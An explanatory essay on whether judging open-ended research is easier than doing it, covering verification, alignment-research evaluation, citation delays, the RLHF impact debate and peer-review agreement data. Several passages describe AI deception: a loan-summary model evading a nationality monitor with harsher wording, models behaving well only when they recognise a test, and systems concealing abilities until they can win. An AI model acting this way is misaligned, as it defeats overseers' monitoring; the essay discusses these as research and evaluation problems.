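# Why open-ended research has no answer key, and whether judging it is easier than doing it

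## What is an answer key, and how much of a research result can it cover?

Open-ended research is work on a question for which nobody has fixed the methods, the stopping point or the standard of success in advance. A chemist measuring the boiling point of a new compound knows when the work is done, but a chemist asking why some compounds make good antibiotics has to decide along the way what to try, when to stop and what would count as an explanation. Other people then have to judge whether the result is any good.

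Generation means producing a piece of work, and evaluation means judging how good it is. Evaluation that ends in a definite yes or no is often called verification. The difference between generation and evaluation now matters in practice because developers train artificial intelligence (AI) systems largely by scoring what the systems produce. It matters most in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Several researchers in the field hope for automated alignment research, in which AI systems do most of the research and people judge or steer the results. This depends on people having some standard for judging the results.

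### A sum, a program and a research question

A teacher who sets the sum 417 + 386 can write down the answer, 803, before any pupil starts. Any other teacher would write the same number, and checking a pupil's answer against it takes a second.

An employer who wants a program that sorts lists of names can write tests that run it on twelve lists and compare the output with the correct order. The tests run quickly and give everyone the same result. But they cover only the cases their author thought of, so a program can pass all twelve and still crash on an empty list.

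The question "Does this way of training a language model make it less deceptive?" has no answer key, because somebody would have to do the research first to write one. (A language model is an AI system that produces text, such as the one behind a chatbot.)

The teacher's sheet is an answer key, which is a standard that is set before the work starts, accepted by all judges, easy to apply, and sufficient to determine whether an output is right. The standard must also exist when the output is judged, because one that appears ten years later can't help someone who must decide today.

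The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), lists five properties that make a task easy to verify:

1. Everyone agrees what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at once.
4. The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. The check can rank solutions by degree, as well as pass or fail them.

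An answer key supplies the first four. The fifth is useful but not required, and Wei notes that most AI benchmarks (standard sets of test items with a scoring rule) lack it for any single item. The sum has all four. The sorting program has them to the extent that its tests cover the ways it could fail. The question about deceptive models has none of them as it stands.

How easy an answer is to check depends partly on work done in advance. In Wei's example of adding two 900-digit numbers, a checker without the correct total has to do about as much work as the person who added them. Checking is trivial with the total in hand, because somebody has already done that work. Test cases for a program are the same kind of preparation. A sudoku needs less of it, since the rules are enough to test any filled grid, including one that nobody has seen before.

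Some research does come with a key. Wei gives the example of an unsolved problem, finding the smallest hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons. A mathematician who doesn't know the best answer can still measure any proposed packing at once and see whether it beats the previous record, so the standard of success is as firm as a teacher's answer key. Wei's opposite example is a made-up diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a general population. People disagree about whether checking is generally easier than doing.

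Wei therefore predicts that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He calls this verifier's law. His evidence is that most well-known AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI systems have so far solved them. That evidence is weaker than it looks because, as he also says, a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular. Verifier's law still has a plausible mechanism, since AI systems learn from scores during training and can learn more when accurate scores are easy to get.

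### Crisp tasks, fuzzy tasks, and fuzzy tasks that people get wrong

In 2024 the alignment researcher Jan Leike proposed that tasks lie on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a British government body, define these terms in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). A crisp task has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Their examples include proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about an output. They count drawing a conclusion from a research paper and naming the objects in a photograph as fuzzy tasks.

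People can reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, though hardly anyone can write down the rule for doing so. Other fuzzy tasks also lack clear criteria, but human judgement on them is systematically flawed, so people tend to err in the same direction. Bowkis and colleagues call these hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light waves supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

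Adding judges makes a majority verdict more reliable when their judgement is noisy, but can make it less reliable when their judgement is flawed. If nine judges each give the right verdict 70% of the time, independently, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time. If a shared misconception means each judge is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right about 10% of the time, and adding judges lowers that further. The judges agree with each other equally often in both cases, so their agreement doesn't reveal the misconception.

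That makes the category hard to use. Physicists in 1880 could not look up whether their judgement about the aether was sound. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying the problem with tasks that are easy for a specialist to supervise but hard for anyone else, so that the specialist's judgement can replace the missing answer key. They also argue that errors of this kind could go unnoticed throughout a whole programme of automated alignment research.

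### One paper and five questions

Imagine a paper whose authors claim that a new training method makes a language model less deceptive. They ran the model through a benchmark of 200 scenarios in which it had an opportunity to deceive someone. Before the new training it did so in 30% of them, and afterwards in 12%. A judge who wants to know whether this is a good piece of research has at least five things to find out:

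1. Does the code run?
2. Do the numbers replicate?
3. Does the benchmark measure deception?
4. Does the result carry over to stronger models?
5. Was the question worth asking?

Whether a paper's code runs is as clear-cut as any question in research, provided the paper comes with code. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) classified papers from NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference. Of the 687 papers whose released materials its software could verify, 13% came without code.

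Replication can also have an answer key, but someone has to build it. *RECLAIM* is a set of 100 papers for testing whether AI agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work on a computer) can reproduce published results. For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues fixed in advance which result to reproduce, how close a run had to come, and how much computing time it could use. For one paper on image recognition, the target was an accuracy of 79.42% on a named test set. The papers were grouped by what their authors had released. The best agent in each group reproduced 41% of the papers with code, data and trained models, 27% of those without the trained models, and 15% of those without code. These rates are a poor guide to what AI can do at best, because each of the four agents had one attempt per paper and the strongest commercial systems were not tested. They do show that a task can be hard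 even when the standard for success is fixed. People find replication hard as well. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, Raff reported in 2019 that he had reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using their authors' code.

Even here, applying the key takes some judgement. An AI grader scored each run from its logs, and human graders scored the same runs without seeing its marks. Their agreement on which runs had succeeded was 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. Someone also has to choose the tolerance. If the true rate of deception in the imagined paper is 12%, chance alone will put the measured rate on 200 scenarios anywhere from about 7.5% to 16.5% in 95 out of 100 repetitions, so a tolerance of one percentage point would fail many faithful replications. The fall from 30% to 12% is far too large to be due to chance, but a fall from 15% to 12% could easily be. Researchers often leave this calculation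 out. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail.

So far, a careful judge can rely on standards that most colleagues would accept. The benchmark is harder to judge. The share of scenarios in which the model deceives is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that cannot be measured, in this case whether the model would mislead its users or developers to get something it wanted. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for how well a measure fits its target. A perfect replication is no evidence of construct validity, because a benchmark that measures the wrong thing will measure the wrong thing again on the second run.

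*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why deception is particularly hard to evaluate. The paper focuses on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. An opossum that plays dead fools predators by reflex, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude, and would play differently against a different opponent. To tell a reflex from a bluff in a language model, evaluators must establish what the model would have done if the other party had believed something else, and a benchmark score seldom shows this.

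Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which the monitor missed. It may have planned the concealment, or it may only have picked up a habit of harsher wording for some groups. Smith and colleagues lean towards habit because the training was so narrow, but say that further investigation is needed to tell. They also point out that many test scenarios ask a model to play a part, and that a model that lies in character may not intend to fool anybody. A prompt can even change what a model takes to be true, in which case a statement that looks like a lie is an honest mistake.

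Each of these could make the imagined paper's conclusion wrong even if its numbers are correct. For example, the score may have fallen from 30% to 12% because the new training taught the model to decline role-play, while the model remained just as likely to mislead a real user.

Judges can agree well about deception when they have written criteria. In *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in software work, two researchers separately labelled 100 responses and gave the same label to 92% of one half and 90% of the other. Those rates are high, though they aren't corrected for chance agreement. For one half, the researchers looked for cases where a model recognised that a task was impossible and still gave a misleading final answer. Criteria like that make the question fairly precise, but people can still dispute whether they pick out the behaviour that matters. They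 would also leave open Smith and colleagues' question of whether the model was bluffing or playing dead.

Any claim that the result carries over to stronger models is a prediction. Part of it can be checked later, when anyone can apply the method to next year's model and rerun the benchmark. It is harder to check for models that can recognise a test and behave well while it lasts, because a good score from such a model is much weaker evidence. Jan Leike, in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), describes today's alignment work as "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what the models produce. He expects many current methods to work differently once that stops being true. For now, a judge has to estimate how well the result will hold under those harder conditions, and experts who accept every number in the paper can give quite different estimates.

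Nobody writes a standard in advance for whether a research question was worth asking. That depends on what the authors could have studied instead and on what others later do with the result, and judges have to rely on their sense of the field.

### Why alignment research has more of the later questions

Capabilities research, the work of making AI systems more able, faces these questions too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" work, they check whether a precise measure improved. In normal science, they judge whether an experiment was well run, how to interpret it and what to try next. These judgments are fuzzier, but experiments and mathematics keep bringing people closer to agreement. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people have little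 to go on beyond thinking about it, and their record of reaching agreement is much weaker. Capabilities research includes a great deal of "number go up" work and some normal science, while alignment research includes some "number go up" work, a lot of normal science and some conceptual research.

A team that wants a model to write better programs can have it write programs and count how many work. The benchmark may be poor, and Bean and colleagues found weaknesses across language-model benchmarks in general, but the team will find out when customers complain. A team that wants a model never to betray its users can't measure that directly. Bowkis and colleagues point out that the decisive test would be to see whether a powerful model does something harmful once people rely on it, and nobody can safely run that test. Alignment researchers therefore work with proxies throughout, and somebody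 has to judge how much evidence each one gives about the real goal.

Charlie Griffin, a colleague of theirs, describes this as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), he compares it to testing a drug. Giving the drug to patients is informative but may kill them, while testing it in a petri dish is safe but may mislead. Someone who wants an AI system that makes money can move gradually from safe to direct feedback, from a pretend trading account to a real one and then to the value of a whole company, and can survive some failures. Even a vague question, such as whether a research idea is good, can eventually be checked against benchmark scores. Griffin suspects that alignment may have no feedback that is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct, but he presents this as an open question.

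Leike is more hopeful. He lists several areas of alignment research that already have numerical measures of progress. For the rest, he suggests writing a detailed marking scheme, letting AI researchers optimise against it, and revising it until it becomes hard to cheat. In the same post he calls automated alignment research "a hard fuzzy task" and reports that his team made little progress on such tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. A marking scheme would give judges of the deception paper a fixed standard that is easy to apply. Whoever writes the scheme would still have to decide which behaviour counts as deception and how much weight a result on today's models deserves, and the experts had already disagreed on those points.

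## Why not wait and see which research turns out well?

The judges of the deception paper could wait ten years before giving a verdict. By then, other researchers will have built on its training method or dropped it, and developers who adopted the method will know more about whether their models mislead people. Historians judge old science this way, and it seems fairer than asking a panel to guess.

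Waiting to see how a paper turns out doesn't help anyone who must decide now. Even someone who could wait would have to work out how much of what happened was due to the paper, and whether the result was good.

### Papers that slept for decades

Citations, the references that later papers make to earlier ones, are the usual record of what became of a piece of research. According to *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016), papers that attract a considerable number of citations commonly receive most of them within three to five years. A few papers go unnoticed for a long time and then, almost suddenly, attract a lot of attention. The information scientist Anthony van Raan called these sleeping beauties.

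Early studies found few of them, but those studies used small sets of papers and arbitrary cut-offs for how long a paper had to sleep and how many citations it then had to collect. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, replaced the cut-offs with a single score, the beauty coefficient B. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its best year. For every year up to the peak, they measured how far the paper's actual citations fell below the line, divided the gap by the actual citations (or by 1 if there were none), and added up the results:

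B = sum, from year 0 to the peak year, of (line − citations) ÷ max(1, citations)

If a paper gets no citations for nine years and 20 in the tenth, the line climbs by two citations a year, so the yearly gaps are 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 18, and B is 90. A paper whose yearly citations grew steadily from 0 to 20 would lie on the line and score 0. If the first paper had picked up two citations in each of its nine quiet years, it would score only 36, because its yearly gaps would be smaller and each would be divided by two. Ke and colleagues dated a paper's awakening to the point where its citations fell furthest below the line.

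They computed B for 22.4 million papers in the Web of Science, a database that covers most fields from 1900 to 2011, and for about 385,000 physics papers. These are five of the 15 highest scorers in the larger set:

| Paper | Published | Awoke | Years asleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson on lines and planes of closest fit (statistics) | 1901 | 2002 | 101 |
| Freundlich on adsorption in solutions (chemistry) | 1906 | 2002 | 96 |
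| Wilson on probable inference (statistics) | 1927 | 1999 | 72 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete (physics) | 1935 | 1994 | 59 |
| Hummers and Offeman on preparing graphitic oxide (chemistry) | 1958 | 2007 | 49 |

All 15 papers drew little attention for at least 46 years, and the median was 67. Einstein was among their authors, so fame did not guarantee early attention. Ke and colleagues suggest that a paper can be overlooked because its topic is premature.

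They conclude that sleeping beauties are far from exceptional, meaning that the scores form a continuous range with no gap between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Long delays are still uncommon. Only 1% of the papers scored above about 33, and the imagined paper with its ten-year wait scores well above that. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, van Raan (2015) also reports from his earlier work that the chance of awakening from a deep sleep drops rapidly as the sleep gets longer. Waiting five years probably gives a decent forecast of most papers' eventual citations, but a very bad one for the papers in the table.

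Nobody can tell in advance which papers will be recognized late, because until then they look the same as worthless ones. The Web of Science data also included 12.8 million papers, over a third of the total, that had no citations. Many were recent. Ke and colleagues left the uncited papers out, and some of them may not be recognized for many decades.

Experts in a paper's own field may struggle to foresee its eventual use. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% got at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines. In 1977 the anthropologist Wayne Zachary published a study of how a small group split in two. Hardly anyone noticed it for about 30 years, until the physicists Girvan and Newman used the social network he had recorded to test a method for finding communities in networks. Network scientists then adopted his network as a standard test case. A reviewer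 in 1977 could not have known about a field that didn't exist yet, and the study's later fame had little to do with whether Zachary was right about the group.

A citation count measures how much attention a paper gets from other authors. Ke and colleagues list the paper's quality and timeliness as reasons for that attention, but also its topic, its age and its authors' reputation. Many models of citation also include cumulative advantage, where papers that already have many citations are more likely to get new ones, so early luck leads to more citations later. An author who cites a paper to refute it adds as much to the count as one who relies on it.

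Different users also recognize a paper's value at different times. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) measured delayed recognition twice for the same biomedical papers, once from citations in other papers and once from citations in patents. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Whether scientists had been slow to notice a paper therefore barely predicted whether inventors had been. All of these weaknesses also affect studies that test peer review by comparing reviewers' scores with later citations.

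### Working out what a paper changed

Suppose a developer adopts the method from the deception paper, and complaints about its chatbot giving misleading answers fall from 1,000 a month to 400. Even a historian with perfect records would still have to work out whether the paper caused any of that drop.

1. The developer also cleaned up its training data that year. When its engineers retrain the chatbot without the method, complaints rise to 600 a month, so the method accounts for 200 of the 600 fewer complaints.
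2. Without the paper, the developer would have used an older method rather than none. With the older method complaints would have been 550, which leaves 150.
3. Another laboratory was eight months away from publishing the same idea. The paper therefore prevented 150 complaints a month for eight months, or 1,200 in all, and none after that.

The developer can observe the first drop directly, and can find the 600 and the 550 by running more experiments. Nobody can observe the eight months, because they depend on what would have happened without the paper, and its publication may be why the other laboratory moved on to something else. If the true figure were four years, the paper would deserve six times the credit.

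Credit for separate contributions can also add up to more than the total gain. If the method works only on the cleaned data, removing either one loses the whole gain, so each could be credited with all of it. Any rule for dividing the gain between them is a convention. The calculation so far leaves out effects beyond complaints. A more trustworthy chatbot may attract more users, which may bring in more money for building stronger systems. Whether that counts for or against the paper depends on what one thinks of stronger systems.

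Judging research by how it turns out undervalues useful negative results the most. Suppose a team tries a promising way of detecting lies, finds that it fails, and publishes the result. Ten other teams that would have spent six months each on the idea read the paper and do something else. The paper has saved five years of work, but people rarely cite the reason they didn't start a project, so it may get only two or three citations. If a developer also reads the paper and decides not to rely on the detector, that decision may prevent an accident, but the outcome looks the same as if there had never been any danger.

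### The dispute over human feedback

If waiting works anywhere in alignment, it should work for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), because few pieces of alignment research have had such large and visible consequences. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the first model then learns to give answers that the second scores highly. Alignment researchers did much of the early work, and OpenAI used the technique in ChatGPT, which it released in late 2022.

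In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He wrote that the simplest plausible plans for alignment have people evaluate what a model does and then train the model on those evaluations. He expected such plans to run into problems where people can't evaluate well, but thought researchers could hardly study those problems until somebody had built the basic version. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also need much of the same machinery.

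The main criticism of RLHF was that it made AI more useful and profitable, and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano gave three replies. Training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well, so RLHF added little to profits. Companies would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially. And early progress leaves less room for a sudden rush later, when the systems are more dangerous. (The stored-up potential for such a rush is called an "overhang".) His "wild" guess was that his work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a per cent during those years and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days nearer.

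Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the essay appeared, disagreed in the comments. He thought that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, that this was worth something like $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and that RLHF had caused most of ChatGPT's success. Christiano called the figure unreasonable. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded because its chat window was free and convenient, and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had already become.

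Their exchange illustrates the counterfactual problem well because they went on to settle part of it. Habryka explained that he was counting all investment in AI, some $200–500 billion a year, and on that basis Christiano was probably happy to accept the $10 billion. Christiano then guessed that the whole release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka guessed closer to 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the extra money would go more directly into building general AI and the race would draw in more companies. Estimating the effect of RLHF would still require multiplying by its share of ChatGPT's success, which Habryka put at half or more and Christiano put far lower.

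Later events didn't help much in judging RLHF's impact. In February 2023 analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users two months after launch, and Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by half. But the figure measures ChatGPT's popularity and is little evidence of how much RLHF contributed to it. That month Microsoft also released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that became notorious for unhinged replies. Observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka took this as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF couldn't produce a viable product. Christiano thought that Microsoft had trained it badly, and that training a model to imitate good examples could work much better.

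Christiano did concede that hindsight gave some reason to doubt his work's impact. The argument he found most compelling was that most of the follow-up research didn't work on the models of the time. He had expected techniques like debate to become interesting with models about a hundred times smaller than the ones they needed, so researchers could have waited.

By 2025 the argument had moved from how much RLHF sped up AI development to whether this kind of alignment work is good at all. In *ASI existential risk*, Michael Nielsen (2025) accepts that RLHF made ChatGPT politer and that alignment techniques reduce some risks, at least in the short term. But he thinks they also make AI acceptable to customers, governments and the press, and so speed the arrival of artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning systems that outperform people at virtually everything. He sees the basic danger as the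 destructive power such systems would put into the world, whoever controls them, and thinks making them obedient does little to reduce it. He believes many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made a catastrophe more likely, though he very much hopes he is wrong.

*What just happened?*, a later post by a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, disputes Christiano's counterfactuals. It recounts how people who called themselves alignment researchers built RLHF chatbots at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, often on the grounds that somebody else would do it anyway. That somebody else was frequently another alignment researcher with the same excuse. Each group might then truthfully claim to have made little difference, even though together they made a large one. The post also criticizes the overhang argument, which people used to justify faster progress in algorithms, investment and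 public awareness. If all of these speed up at once, little is left to slow things down later.

The same post has a more direct answer to Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well. OpenAI reported that its evaluators preferred answers from a model trained with human feedback to those from GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. This is strong evidence if GPT-3 had been trained to imitate good answers, as the post says, but much weaker if it hadn't. I would put more weight on a test that trained the same model both ways and let users choose between the answers.

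Yet the author declines to say that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because the author doesn't trust anyone to reason reliably about consequences on that scale.

Others count the same commercial success as a benefit. An "alignment tax" is whatever a developer gives up in performance or money to make a system safer. *The case for a negative alignment tax* presents RLHF as an early example of alignment work that pays for itself, while granting that RLHF probably won't work for much stronger systems. In *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, Gleave argues that the world is only as safe as its least safe model, now that developers in several countries build advanced AI. He therefore recommends aiming for safety techniques good enough to be a competitive advantage, which is very close to what Nielsen fears about RLHF.

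More than three years after Christiano's essay, the dispute over whether RLHF research did more good than harm is roughly where it began. An experiment could show how much RLHF adds to a chatbot, but none can rerun 2017 to 2022 without OpenAI's alignment team. Whether an earlier start made things safer also depends on how the arrival of much more powerful AI goes, which people will learn only when it happens.

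### Correcting errors by trying again

Scientists have always worked with slow and unclear verdicts, because progress seldom depends on any single verdict being right. Bowkis and colleagues attribute this to iteration, in which researchers propose several hypotheses, build on them, find that some fail, and revise. Physicists corrected their belief in the luminiferous aether this way. Nobody had to judge the idea correctly in 1880, because a few years later Michelson and Morley looked for the Earth's motion through the aether and did not find it.

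Iteration works less well where tests are less decisive, and Bowkis and colleagues give psychology as their example. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported its attempt to repeat 100 published psychology studies. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, while only 36% of the repeats did. A failed repeat doesn't prove the original wrong, but many psychologists had been building on findings weaker than they looked, and the correction came years late. A field can also become less reliable over time, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that at any given moment most alignment research could be right, or most of it wrong, without anyone being able to tell which.

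Bowkis and colleagues see a worse problem than slowness for alignment. Iteration works only if mistakes show up and people can try again afterwards. Since the decisive test of a powerful system is its deployment, a mistake may first show up as the harm that the research was supposed to prevent. Physicists wasted some effort on the aether, but a system capable of overpowering the people who would correct it might not allow a second attempt. Bowkis and colleagues therefore conclude that the hardest judgements have to be right the first time.

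The case against waiting is weaker where failures can be fixed afterward. A developer can retrain a chatbot that insults its users, and much of the field's daily work is closer to that than to trusting a superintelligence to be safe. Christiano made this point in defence of RLHF, arguing that most fields progress by solving the real problems in front of them one at a time. He also proposed rehearsing the dangerous case on a small scale, where nobody gets hurt. Researchers can train a weak model under a weak overseer, let the model learn to fool that overseer, and have a stronger overseer check what happened. The stronger overseer's check serves as the missing answer key.

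Some recent work does get this ordinary kind of feedback. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported on AI agents that had researched ten common alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). By the company's own measurements, the agents' methods improved scores on safety benchmarks without making the model less capable, and outperformed experienced researchers' ideas. The best method also held up in a separate audit with longer conversations and on a model 4.5 times larger. The larger model is the most interesting check because it tests a small version of the move from today's systems to stronger ones. But people could still test that model safely, and the audit is itself a proxy.

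The two sides disagree about whether such rehearsals carry over. Christiano expects large similarities between a weak system that games a weak overseer and a strong system that games a strong one, because he expects developers to train both in much the same way. A commenter on his essay replied that a future system may pick up harmless-looking knowledge for a long time and combine it only once it can win, so studying a weak model that never does this would reveal little about one that will. Empirical work on present models can narrow the disagreement, for instance by checking whether lessons from each generation hold for the next. But it can't settle the question before the first system strong enough to matter, so that system's developer will have to decide based on experts' interpretation of the evidence.

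## How far do expert reviewers agree?

A developer who relies on experts to interpret the evidence will want to know whether other experts would interpret it the same way. To test this, two groups of experts have to judge the same work without seeing each other's verdicts.

*Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes an early test of reviewer agreement that Peters and Ceci ran in 1982. They took twelve articles that prestigious psychology journals had already printed, replaced the authors' affiliations with invented low-status ones, and sent the articles back to the same journals. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. Nine articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for serious methodological flaws. But the result could reflect chance, since the sample was so small, or bias against the low-status affiliations.

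### The NeurIPS experiments

The NeurIPS conference has properly tested reviewer agreement twice. In 2014 the programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked 170 of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each to two committees. They split the reviewers between the committees at random, but split the area chairs (senior researchers who oversee the reviewing of each paper) by hand so that both committees had the right expertise. Each paper had at least three reviewers, and authors answered each set of reviews separately. The area chairs knew which papers were duplicates, but the reviewers did not.

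The committees both accepted 22 of the 166 papers they finished reviewing, both rejected 101, and disagreed about the other 43, or 25.9% (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*).

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on a larger scale and described it in Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. They duplicated 10% of the submissions, assigned twice the usual number of reviewers to each, and split the reviewers at random between the copies. This time they didn't tell the area chairs about the duplication either. Of the 882 duplicated papers still under review when the first reviews came out, both committees accepted 99 and rejected 580. They disagreed on the other 203 (23.0%). Submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, but the committees agreed about as often as before.

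The 580 include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. The chairs counted these as agreements, which is reasonable because authors tend to withdraw papers that are likely to be rejected. Excluding the withdrawn papers, the committees disagreed on 203 of 764 papers, or 26.6%.

Before the 2014 results came out, Cortes guessed that the committees would disagree on 25% of papers, Lawrence guessed 20%, and the median guess in a public forecast was about 30%. The result was in line with these guesses, but it still caused a stir because people noticed that one committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

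### How much of the agreement is luck

Suppose a conference receives 800 papers and each of two committees accepts 200. Both accept 100 of the same papers and both reject 500, so they agree on 600 out of 800, or 75%. If each committee instead picked its 200 papers at random, they would both accept about 50 of the same papers and both reject about 450, so they would agree on about 62.5% of papers by chance.

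Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, measures how far two judges get from luck towards full agreement:

kappa = (agreement − luck) ÷ (1 − luck) = (0.75 − 0.625) ÷ (1 − 0.625) = 1/3

The real conferences come out close to the round figures:

| | Drawn from a hat | Round figures | NeurIPS 2014 | NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 50 | 100 | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepts | 300 | 200 | 43 | 203 |
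| Neither accepts | 450 | 500 | 101 | 580 |
| All papers | 800 | 800 | 166 | 882 |
| Agreement | 62.5% | 75% | 74.1% | 77.0% |

Beygelzimer and colleagues express kappa as a percentage improvement over a random baseline, and put it at 31% for 2014 and 35% for 2021.

The results caused a stir because, with the same figures, the second committee rejects 100 of the 200 papers that the first accepts. The committees agree on most papers because they reject most papers, so an author learns much less from an acceptance than 75% suggests. In the real experiments, one committee rejected 49.5% of the papers that the other accepted in 2014, and 50.6% in 2021. The 2014 figure is uncertain because each committee accepted only about 40 of the duplicated papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that one committee would accept between 38% and 64% of the papers that the other accepted.

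Some of the disagreement is about papers that could have gone either way. In 2021, area chairs could mark a decision that might move up or down. Counting these cases as agreement lowers the rate of disagreement from 23.0% to 16.0%. Area chairs also saw the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two had disagreed, and were asked what they thought. In 48% of responses, the area chair said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. Another 45% stood by their own committee, and 7% thought the other committee was right. But for 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

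No conference seems to have repeated the test since. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, calls the 2014 and 2021 experiments the only direct measurements, and tries to estimate how often two committees would disagree from the public scores of another conference, ICLR. Huang's model separates each paper's underlying quality from reviewer noise, then simulates two committees for every paper. From 2017 to 2025, the simulated committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers, with no robust trend. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because with four reviewers per paper the model gives 21.9% disagreement, while the 2021 experiment found 26.6%.

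In 2026, a large randomised experiment at ICML, another machine-learning conference, required some reviewers to work without language models and let others use them in limited ways. Dudík (2026) reports in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that this made almost no difference to decisions. The experiment compared rules for reviewers, so it can't show how often two committees would agree on the same paper.

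Individual reviewers agree less than committees do. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) analyzed reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences and found that independent reviewers put pairs of papers in the same order 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That is about 0.22 on the same scale as kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### Grant applications

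Agreement can be lower still when reviewers judge research that nobody has done yet. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds biomedical research largely on the basis of reviewers' scores. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH's process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about the quality of the applications, either in the scores or in the written critiques. An application's result seemed to depend more on its reviewers than on the research it proposed.

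Reviewers disagree partly because they use the scale differently. Each reviewer gave worse scores to applications in which they had found more weaknesses, but some lowered their scores more than others for the same number of weaknesses, as the team explained in Hamilton (2018), *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*. Reviewers could therefore agree about an application's weaknesses and still score it differently, although Pier and colleagues found that the critiques didn't agree either.

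These numbers probably understate how well reviewers can judge applications. According to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*, the NIH had funded all of the applications, some immediately and the rest after revision. No application was poor, so the reviewers had to separate the good from the excellent. When applications are that close in quality, their scores will depend more on differences between reviewers. Adding 25 very weak applications would have raised the measured agreement even if the reviewers' judgment was no better.

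Discussion made the reviewers look more reliable than they were. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for full agreement. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After panel discussion, agreement within a panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. Someone who watched one panel converge might have concluded that it had found the right answer, when another panel was converging on a different one.

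Reviewers for other funders have agreed more. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites studies that measured the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from the proposals rather than the reviewers. It was 0.18 to 0.37 across nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 in six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found high agreement among reviewers of applications to a European Union scheme, both before and after they met to reach a consensus.

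Nobody has clearly established which reviewers or procedures produce more agreement. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see whether agreement was associated with reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another, the research area, or how thorough the review was. Several of these had a statistically significant association with agreement, but most of the effects were small.

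### Leike's argument from reviewer agreement

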